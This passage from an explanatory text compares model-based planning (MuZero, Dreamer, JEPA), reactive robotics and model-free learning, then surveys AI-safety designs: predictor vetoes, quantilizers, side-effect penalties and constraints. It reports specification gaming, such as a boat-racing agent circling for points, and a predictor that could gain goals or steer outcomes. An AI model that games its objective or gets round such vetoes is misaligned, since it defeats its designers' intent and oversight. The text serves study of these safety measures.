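AlphaZero's design needs a perfect simulator, which a delivery robot doesn't have. MuZero does without one and learns a model from experience. It has three parts:

- A representation function turns past observations, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
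- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The tree search then runs as before, except that each position in the tree is a hidden state and the dynamics function replaces the rules. MuZero uses the real game only to find out which moves are legal in the current position. Further down the tree, it relies on having learned not to predict illegal moves.

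Nothing in the training requires a hidden state to look like a board. Training takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the actions into the model, and compares the predictions with what happened over five steps:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\, \ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\, r^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k},\, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\, p^k) \,\Big]$$

The terms penalise errors in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities. Here $u$ is the reward received, $z$ is the later return, and $\pi$ is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. A further term again keeps the weights small. The model does not have to represent anything that does not affect the reward, value or move probabilities, such as the colour of the board.

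MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,920% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which was model-free. MuZero outscored R2D2 on 42 of the games.

Searching at the moment of choice contributed a lot to MuZero's performance in Go. The agent kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, though it had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second, and it did as well as a search with the true rules. The search helped less on Atari, where performance levelled off at around 100 simulations and the agent already played well with a single one, which amounts to following its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard model-free method on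 one game, Ms. Pacman, the agent learned more slowly and ended up with a much lower score. On that game, search seems to have helped more in training than in choosing moves.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

If much of the benefit comes from training, an agent might do all its planning in advance. The idea goes back to Dyna, a 1990 design that trained a policy on a mixture of real and simulated experience. Its best-known descendants, the Dreamer agents, first learn a world model from recorded experience. Each agent then runs its current policy inside the model, starting from recorded situations, which its developers call imagination. The model predicts the rewards, and training makes actions that led to high predicted returns more likely. In the real environment, the agent just applies the policy, which is much faster than searching. It can also record what happens, improve the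 model and repeat the training.

Researchers have tested these agents on collecting diamonds in the game Minecraft, with a newly generated world in every episode. An agent has to gather materials and make a series of tools before it can mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a graded series of easier tasks. Every agent its developers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game.

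Its successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds without practising in the game at all, though this doesn't show that it can obtain them reliably. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned a model with two billion parameters from a fixed set of recordings, then trained its policy entirely inside that model. It outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. It also outperformed policies that only imitated the recorded players, so practising inside the model improved performance beyond what imitation alone achieved.

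### Predicting observations or a latent state

A world model that works from camera images can predict the next image, or it can compress the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. Predicting latent states takes less computation than generating an image for every step of every candidate plan. MuZero's hidden state is a latent state, and PlaNet and the Dreamer agents also plan or train in latent space.

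Researchers disagree about what should shape the latent state in training. PlaNet and the third version of Dreamer learn to reconstruct the observation from it, so it has to retain most of what the camera saw. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He argues that an agent shouldn't try to predict everything it will see, because many details are unpredictable and most don't matter to its task. A warehouse camera picks up flickering lights and blowing scraps of paper, and a model that has to reproduce them uses up capacity on details that don't affect any plan. A JEPA instead encodes both the present observation and the next one and learns to predict the second encoding from the first, so the encoder can leave out whatever can't be predicted.

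According to Murphy, a small model trained to minimise its error over a whole image may do best by predicting the background well, since the background covers most of the pixels, and neglect a small moving object that matters for control. LeCun's approach aims to avoid this failure.

But a model that doesn't have to reconstruct images can collapse, which means its encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers, such as all zeros. The next list is then easy to predict but carries no information about the image. One remedy is to take the prediction target from a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly. Another is to reward encodings that vary from image to image. Zhu cites LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA that learns stably from raw images by pushing its encodings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution.

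LeCun is right that planning doesn't require reconstruction, since MuZero had already planned without it. It is less clear that reconstruction is wasteful, because it gives the model a lot to learn from when rewards are rare. In tests that removed one training signal at a time from the third Dreamer's latent state, performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. A JEPA is meant to get an equally plentiful signal from its own encodings.

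Results so far are mixed. Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA 2, a model trained this way on video, could control robots in unfamiliar settings without further training in them. But on many parts of a Meta test of picking which of two videos breaks the laws of physics, the model did little better than chance, while people scored close to 100%.

### What an explicit model offers

Supporters of explicit models claim that an agent can reuse the same model for new goals. The robot's estimate that the ramp leads to a fall 10% of the time doesn't depend on how bad a fall is. If repairs become cheaper and a fall is worth −20, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and a robot that plans at decision time switches to it on the next trip. Murphy notes that such an agent can learn its model from data without rewards and then use it with any reward function. For goals that are easier to show than to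 score, Zhu describes encoding a picture of the desired result and searching for actions whose predicted end state is close to that encoding.

This advantage depends on the design. MuZero's model learns to predict the rewards and values of one task, so it may have discarded information that a different task needs. A Dreamer agent can keep its world model when the goal changes but must retrain its policy. Adapting to a new environment is harder than adapting to a new goal. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that AlphaZero's design worked for three games, but a network that had learned chess could not play Go well.

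A second claim is that agents with models need fewer real trials, which matters when a failed trial can damage a robot. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a version of MuZero that repeatedly searched old games again with its latest network to produce better training targets. With 200 million frames of play per Atari game, it reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 431% for the best model-free agent given as many frames. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has used a generative world model since early 2026 to simulate events its cars rarely meet, such as tornadoes. Agents with models can still need far more practice than people do. The third Dreamer took 100 million steps to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft, vastly more than a person needs, though a person starts the game already knowing what a pickaxe is for.

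The third claim, that people can inspect a plan before the agent carries it out, is the weakest for the systems described here. A planner that uses the cross-entropy method produces a list of intended actions with a predicted reward, and if its model can reconstruct images, an engineer could watch the predicted trip. MuZero's plan passes through hidden states that have no set meaning, so an engineer can read the moves but not the situations the model predicts they will lead to. *HaM-World* makes its model partly inspectable by organising part of the latent state around a learned energy-like quantity that engineers can plot and test, though this helps them check the model more than any particular plan. A Dreamer agent has no plan to inspect when it acts, because it did its planning during training. Even when a plan is readable, a receding-horizon planner carries out only the first action before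 replanning, so an engineer who approved the whole plan would have approved mostly actions that the robot may never take.

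## The case for acting without explicit prediction

A robot that replans after every action already relies on its sensors as much as on its plans. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that it could drop the plans and the model and just keep sensing its surroundings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) based a general case against building robots around models on this idea.

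He was reacting to robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, and the Stanford Cart. These robots sensed their surroundings, built a model, and passed it to a planner, which worked out a path without looking at the world again. Researchers had partly arranged the environments to suit the robots, and almost nothing in them moved. Even with the most powerful computers of the day, the robots were extremely slow, and most of the computing went into perception and model-building. The Cart lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun.

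Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that ran in parallel. In the first robot, Allen, the bottom layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, stronger for closer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. A second layer added a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, ran on a single chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove the car towards anything that moved, and another stopped it when something was too close, so the cars could follow moving objects and avoid hitting them without predicting collisions.

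Brooks reports that Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation. The comparison is weaker evidence about tasks like Shakey's, which Brooks puts in a different class.

His position was also less extreme than its reputation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his work, quotes his remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all. His robots could store information about the past, but he rejected a central, complete model with an entry for every object. He preferred representations like those in the game-playing program Pengi, which kept track of "the bee that is chasing me now" regardless of whether it was the same bee as two minutes ago.

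### Why behaviour may be easier to learn than a model

The delivery robot might be able to cross a busy lobby safely just by slowing down when somebody comes within two metres and stopping when somebody comes within one. For this it needs to measure only the distance to the nearest person. To predict the next ten seconds, it would have to estimate where each person is going, who is about to stop and check a phone, and how they will all react to a robot.

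Even in a small Markov decision process, a model that predicts outcomes can need far more entries than a policy that maps states directly to actions. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 1,000 × 4 × 1,000 = 4 million entries. A table with a value for each action in each state has 4,000, and a policy table with one action per state has 1,000. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because real environments have structure that a good model can exploit. But a policy can exploit structure too, and it can leave out any detail that doesn't change which action is best.

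*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) concedes much of this, although its theorem supports the other side. The paper notes that accurate models of real systems can be extremely hard to learn, and that the quality of its model limits how well a model-based agent can perform.

Brooks also argued from evolution that moving around and reacting to the world is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once the rest is in place. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, some three billion years after the first single-celled life, while people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. These dates also fit the opposite reading, that progress sped up because symbols were such a powerful invention. Brooks rejected that reading because robots built around symbols had performed worse than his.

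The slogan holds only for the present, because a robot's sensors can't show it a fall that hasn't happened. If a robot at the foot of the ramp doesn't predict the fall, the risk of falling has to affect its choice in some other way. Engineers accounted for such risks when they wired up the behaviours of Brooks's early robots, while model-free reinforcement learning agents learn from the outcomes of their past actions.

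### How a reward reaches earlier states

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, keeps a running estimate of the value of each state and corrects it after every step. Murphy gives the update as

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \,\big]$$

The agent was in state $s_t$, received reward $r_t$, and is now in state $s_{t+1}$. The first two terms in the bracket add the reward to the discounted value of $s_{t+1}$, which gives a new estimate of the value of $s_t$. Subtracting the old estimate gives the TD error. The learning rate $\eta$ (eta), between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves the old estimate towards the new one.

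The agent doesn't need transition probabilities for this, because it observes which state comes next. It also doesn't have to wait until the trip ends, because it uses the stored value of the next state as an estimate of the rest of the trip.

Suppose the robot passes through three states when delivering a parcel: the gate, the aisle and the counter. It gets no reward for the first two steps and a reward of 10 for handing over the parcel at the counter, which ends the trip. All values start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$.

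On the first trip, the robot moves from the gate to the aisle and then to the counter. Both moves leave the estimates at 0, because neither earns a reward and each leads to a state valued at 0. At the counter the robot gets 10, so the counter's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second trip, the aisle leads to the counter, now worth 5, so the aisle's value becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. The gate is still worth 0, because the aisle was worth 0 when the robot arrived there. On the third trip, the gate's value rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 2.25) ≈ 1.01.

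| After trip | Gate | Aisle | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On each trip, the reward affects the value of a state one step further back, and the values settle at 10, 0.9 × 10 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 10. These are the values Bellman's equation gives for this route, and the robot has found them without a model.

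A value for each state isn't quite enough to choose an action, though. To compare the ramp with the corridor, the robot would have to know which state each one leads to, and that takes a model. Q-learning, a version of TD learning, gets round this by storing a value for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The robot then looks up its present state and takes the action with the highest number. After it has learned from many trips, its entries will settle around 4 for the ramp and 6 for the corridor (ignoring discounting), so it takes the corridor. The falls affect this choice through the 4, but the table doesn't record that the ramp can lead to a fall.

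Q-learning can also learn from records of what other policies did, including logs from systems that didn't use reinforcement learning. When the agent stores its value estimates in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the best achievable values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate in the right way. Murphy warns that TD learning can diverge when a neural network replaces the table, because the agent adjusts its estimates towards targets that depend on those same estimates.

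The guarantee also has a price. The robot has to try the ramp in order to learn about it, and each fall costs 50.

### Fast to use, slow to change

A Q-learner can choose an action very quickly because it has already computed the values of its actions and only has to compare a handful of stored numbers. An agent that uses rollouts computes these values when it needs them, and a tree search may run hundreds of simulations before it moves. The difference in speed matters when, for example, a robot has to react in time to avoid being hit by a trolley.

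But the stored number combines what the ramp leads to with how much the robot's owner cares about it, and the robot can't separate the two. When repairs became cheaper in the earlier example, a planner could raise the ramp's value from 4 to 7 at once. A Q-learner stores only the 4, with no record of how much falls contributed to it, so it has to go back up the ramp and learn a new average.

A change in the world causes the same problem. Suppose the counter closes, so that trips there now earn nothing, and the robot has another delivery route from the gate that is worth 5. Starting from the settled values of 8.1, 9 and 10, the first wasted trip lowers only the counter's value, and the second lowers the aisle's as well. The gate's value doesn't change until the third trip, when it drops to 7.09. It falls to 5.57 on the fourth trip and 4.05 on the fifth, after which the robot switches routes.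 A planner given the news of the closure in advance would waste no trips. A planner that had to discover the closure itself would waste one, provided it updated its model to match what it observed.

Psychologists used this difference to study animals before AI researchers took an interest in it. The method is called a devaluation test, and it has three stages:

1. Train an animal to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food.
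2. Away from the lever, make the food unattractive, for example by making the animal ill after eating it.
3. Bring the lever back, deliver no food, and count the presses.

The experimenter must withhold food in the last stage, because otherwise the animal could learn from the unpleasant result of pressing, and any stored value for pressing would change. With no food, an animal that relies on a stored value should press as much as before, because pressing has never led to anything bad. An animal that predicts that pressing brings food, and knows that it no longer wants the food, should press less.

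In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then used illness to put some rats off the first food and others off the second. The rats put off the food they had earned pressed less than the others, so illness alone couldn't explain the drop. They seemed to be using what they knew about the outcome. But Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much longer training kept pressing even after he had devalued the food. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the pattern with two systems in the brain, one that searches a model and one that stores values. The system with the less uncertain estimates controls the action.

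The overtrained rats show the drawback of this second way of deciding, and also why an animal might use it anyway. For an action repeated hundreds of times in a stable environment, a stored value takes little computation to use and is nearly always right. Brooks similarly observed that people's daily lives are mostly routine activity, with little problem-solving or planning.

An agent that has a model can still fail a devaluation test, because it may not use the model for that choice. An agent can also pass without performing a rollout. Many recent policies take the goal as an input, so an engineer can change the parcel's destination by changing the instruction. If training covered enough goals, the policy may respond correctly at once, even though it only maps an observation and an instruction to an action.

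### Broad policies without a planner

Today, policies of this kind are the best evidence for Brooks's view. Richens and colleagues write that model-free agents able to handle many tasks and environments have "largely" borne it out.

Some of the clearest cases are in robotics. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a policy that controlled mobile robots as they cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It takes camera images and an instruction, names the next subtask in words (such as picking up a plate), and produces the movements without simulating their results. In November 2025 the company reported that a later policy, π*0.6, had improved through reinforcement learning on its own attempts and on human corrections. Training more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of the hardest tasks, which included making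 espresso and folding laundry. The method uses a learned value function to distinguish better actions from worse ones, so it takes account of consequences without rollouts, much as TD learning does.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also do well without a separate planner. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained to predict text and then rewarded mainly for correct final answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. Its success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek also tried the tree search that had worked well in AlphaZero, but without success. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the company found it hard to train a value network good enough to guide the search. In 2026 Zhu credited language models with broad abilities in reasoning,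 using tools and solving problems interactively, gained through next-word prediction followed by further training.

These results make it hard to argue that an agent needs an explicit planner to be widely useful. They are weaker evidence that an agent can do without predictions altogether. π0.5 learned largely from demonstrations by people, who could foresee that a plate would break if they dropped it. R1-Zero began with a model trained on an enormous amount of text, and Zhu points out that such text is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to continue it may teach a model how the world works. R1-Zero also generates long chains of reasoning before it answers, and some of that reasoning may do what a planner does.

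Brooks thought his approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence. He dismissed hybrids that put a reasoning system on top of a reactive one, because he thought they only extended the reasoning system's limits a little. He also called the matter "an empirical question". If he was right, it should be possible to build an agent that achieves many different multi-step goals in a complex environment without containing an accurate model of that environment anywhere, including in its network's weights. A test would have to rule out a model learned in training as well as one programmed in. Richens and colleagues claim to have proved that, under certain assumptions, no such agent can exist, and other researchers have found signs of planning inside networks trained without a model.

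## The case for predicting outcomes without maximising over them

Unlike Brooks, who wanted robots to act without predicting, other researchers want agents to keep predicting outcomes but stop searching for the action with the highest predicted score. Predictions are useful for many purposes, from medicine to anticipating accidents, and these researchers think the danger comes from the search. Any score that people write down leaves something out, and a thorough search tends to find the actions for which the omission matters most.

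*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples of agents scoring well without doing what their designers intended. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without completing the race. In another example, researchers evolved simulated creatures to walk fast, but the creatures grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed.

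Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes, with scores for speed spread evenly from 0 to 10. Ten of the routes cut through a workshop, where the robot does damage worth 20 on average, which the score leaves out. A robot that picks a route at random has a 1% chance of going through the workshop. If the ten workshop routes are also the ten fastest, a robot that picks the highest score goes through the workshop every time. The two robots have the same flawed score and the same accurate predictions of travel times, and differ only in how much they search.

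### A predictor that pursues nothing

One way to avoid the search is to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data, much as AIXI weights its programs. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ by averaging over the theories:

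$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\; P(Y \mid X, T)$$

$D$ is the data and $T$ is a theory. A neural network has to approximate the sum because there are far too many theories to list. AIXI would then search for the best action, whereas the Scientist AI only reports the probability.

The system also has to estimate what is true, rather than what people would say. If the data contain the sentence "the ramp is safe", the system records as fact only that someone wrote it. The ramp being safe is one possible cause of the sentence, but the writer may also have been careless or wanted to sell ramps, so the system estimates the probability that the ramp is safe.

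A program could use such estimates to veto another system's actions. The other system proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the program blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose that under one theory, with a weight of 0.8, the ramp is dry and the robot has a 2% chance of falling. Under a second theory, with a weight of 0.2, someone has just polished the ramp and the chance is 40%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%, so a program with a 5% threshold would stop the robot from using the ramp. If the predictor used only the more likely theory, its estimate would be 2% and the program would allow the action.

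The predictor can treat different readings of a vague safety rule as it treats different theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives upper limits on the true probability of harm. A system with enough computing power could estimate these limits even if the developer never wrote the safety rule down. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor would first estimate the likely benefits and harms, and other, partly independent controls would supplement its assessment.

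The main objection is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent. A short program could list the robot's possible actions, query the predictor for the probability that the parcel arrives after each one, carry out the action with the highest probability, and include the new camera images in the next query. Together, the program and the predictor perform all four steps of choosing by outcomes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this, deliberately or by accident. They propose having the predictor check its own answers for harm, and they also call for laws and treaties, since technical measures alone can't prevent misuse. Their design also puts any agency in ordinary code that people can read, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning has its goals somewhere in its weights. This is an advantage, but the combined system is still an agent, and its programmer can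 make its search as extensive as they like.

A predictor might also acquire goals of its own in training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this by requiring what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward, penalise or select it for what happens after people see its predictions. They can't even choose between two saved versions by checking which did better in use. The paper then proves a bound:

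$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make such predictors at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000. $R$ should be small, the argument goes, because a predictor must underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm, and few would do that by accident.

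Those figures are illustrative, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. It also measures danger by what the data support, so an honest predictor can still miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Even a predictor without goals can affect what it predicts. Suppose depositors read a forecast of the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate.

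The choice between the two forecasts determines what happens to the bank, and a predictor trained to be accurate might choose badly. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. For an accurate forecast of $p$, this averages $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. A system that developers selected for low error after publication would therefore learn to give the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank. Bengio and colleagues worry more generally that a system maximising its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

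Their remedy is to have the predictor estimate what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. With no forecast to frighten the depositors, the bank has a 10% chance of failing, so the predictor gives 10%, which happens to stay accurate after publication. But a forecast made this way can be wrong once people read it. If everyone reads that the lifts will be crowded at noon and takes the stairs, the lifts will be empty.

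The 2026 paper instead has the predictor estimate the effect of publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would prove accurate, a separate program picks one by written rules that people can audit. If none would, it picks the one that comes closest. Someone still has to decide what the rules should favour, which is easy for the bank but would be much harder for an election forecast that could help either candidate win.

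### Tests of the veto

Researchers have begun to test whether predictions make agents safer. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on office-style digital tasks with safety policies and on simulated household chores. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, or with a veto that blocked actions predicted to have dangerous consequences and made the agent propose another. In the main tests, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their consequences.

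| Model | Digital safety score: no prediction → veto | Digital completion score: no prediction → veto | Chores completed safely: no prediction → veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

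The veto made all four models safer on the digital tasks, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. On the chores, it clearly helped only Gemini. Optional advice was less useful and lowered the digital safety scores of Qwen and GLM. Agents with the veto also used an average of about 850,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per digital task, 6.3 times as many as agents without predictions.

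Some of the improvement may not come from foresight. Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist when they corrupted the predictions, so making an agent stop and reconsider may help by itself. The experiment used ordinary language models as predictors, so it provides little evidence about a Scientist AI trained from scratch. But Bengio's team plans to adapt existing language models in the short term, and this evidence suggests that doing so would bring a moderate gain in some settings and none in others.

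### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses actions by their expected utility, but it searches less hard than a maximiser does. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

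The attraction is a guarantee about costs that nobody thought to put in the score. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with discounting), and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top $q$ and divides the remaining probabilities by $q$, so that they add up to 1. An action that it keeps in full has $Q(a) = \gamma(a)/q$, one that it discards has $Q(a) = 0$, and one that lies across the cut-off falls in between. So for every action

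$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now take any cost function $c(a)$ that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ keeps the inequality true, and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times when $q = 0.1$. The proof assumes only that $c$ is never negative, so the bound covers workshop damage, market crashes and anything else the designer forgot. The bound also holds when actions tie at the cut-off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that shares the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to the trusted distribution.

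If people use each of the robot's 1,000 routes equally often, the trusted distribution gives every route a probability of 0.001. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks from the 100 fastest, which include the ten workshop routes.

| Method | Average score | Chance of workshop | Average damage | Score minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution ($q = 1$) | 5 | 1% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 9.5 | 10% | 2 | 7.5 |
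| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 9.95 | 100% | 20 | −10.05 |
| Maximiser | 10 | 100% | 20 | −10 |

With $q = 0.1$, the robot gets most of the available speed, and the damage is ten times that of the trusted distribution, the most the bound allows. The damage would be lower if some of the workshop routes were not among the fastest. But the bound doesn't guarantee that quantilizing is worthwhile. If a trip through the workshop did damage worth 200, the trusted distribution would net 5 − 2 = 3 and the quantilizer 9.5 − 20 = −10.5.

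*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and asks where trusted distributions come from. The difficulty of finding a suitable one is the design's main weakness. People's past behaviour may contain almost nothing that works on a new task. If only one action in a million would work, $q$ has to be about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution. Quantilizers could still suit tasks that people sometimes do well. With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer consistently performs like the best of a hundred human attempts. That would be valuable for writing software, but it wouldn't help with a task that nobody has ever managed.

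Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Over three choices, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can be 1,000 times as likely as the trusted distribution to produce a particular sequence. The total harm is still at most ten times as high if each choice does its harm separately, but it can be up to 1,000 times as high if the harm depends on the combination, as when three innocent purchases make a bomb. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes with a polynomial-time algorithm, but it generalises the case in which the harms are independent.

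Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned, and a maximiser learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true objective in all three tasks. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks.

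Quantilizing was a good alternative to maximising a bad score, but copying people was often just as good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting how strongly an agent optimises will probably reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, and that myopic training is more promising. A comment published by Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

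### Penalties for side effects

An agent could go on maximising if its score also counted the damage it does along the way. Nobody can list every kind of damage, so researchers have looked for a general measure. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach:

$$\text{score} = R(s,a) \;-\; \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max\big(\rho(b, z) - \rho(x, z),\; 0\big)$$

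Here $x$ is the state the agent has brought about and $b$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The number $\rho(x,z)$, from 0 to 1, measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to another state $z$, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. Suppose the robot's world has ten states, four of which require an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes those four unreachable, so the average loss is 0.4, and with $\beta = 5$ the penalty is 2. If a shortcut that breaks the vase is worth 10 and the route around it is worth 9, the robot goes around, because 10 − 2 is less than 9.

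The difficulty is choosing the baseline. If it is the starting state, the robot is penalised for every later change, including changes other people make. It would have a reason to stop a customer from eating the sandwich it has just delivered. The baseline could instead be the world as it would be if the robot had never acted, but then the robot can undo what it was rewarded for without penalty. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a parcel off a belt that leads to a crusher. After collecting the reward, it can let the parcel be crushed, because that would have happened without the robot.

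The "stepwise" baseline in the paper's title is meant to block this trick by comparing each action only with doing nothing at the present step. Doing nothing now would leave the rescued parcel intact, so crushing it counts as a side effect. But doing nothing isn't always safe. If the robot is holding a loaded trolley on the ramp and does nothing, the trolley rolls into whoever is at the bottom. Since that also happens in the baseline, the robot isn't penalised for letting go. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges the problem and suggests a better default, such as having a car follow the road, but says it is hard to define one that works for every task. The method also computes reachability between all pairs of states, so a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs.

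### Constraints that no benefit can override

A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. If the shortcut were worth 12, the robot would break the vase, since 12 − 2 is more than 9. A hard constraint avoids this by removing the forbidden actions before the agent compares the rest.

This is simple when the rule forbids something the robot can check directly, such as entering the workshop. It is harder when the rule forbids an outcome, such as injuring someone. Every trip carries some risk of injury, so a robot that refused all risk would never move. The usual answer is to allow an action if the chance of harm is below a limit $\delta$:

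$$a = \arg\max_{a\,:\,P(\text{harm} \mid a)\,\le\,\delta} \mathbb{E}[\,u \mid a\,]$$

The constraint now requires a prediction too, and the maximiser will choose the highest-value action predicted to satisfy it. Small risks also add up. If the limit is a 1% chance of injuring someone per trip, a robot may make a hundred trips with a 0.9% chance each, and the chance of at least one injury is then $1 - 0.991^{100}$, or about 60%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring possibilities below a probability threshold, even extremely remote ones, seriously damages an agent's ability to make rational decisions.

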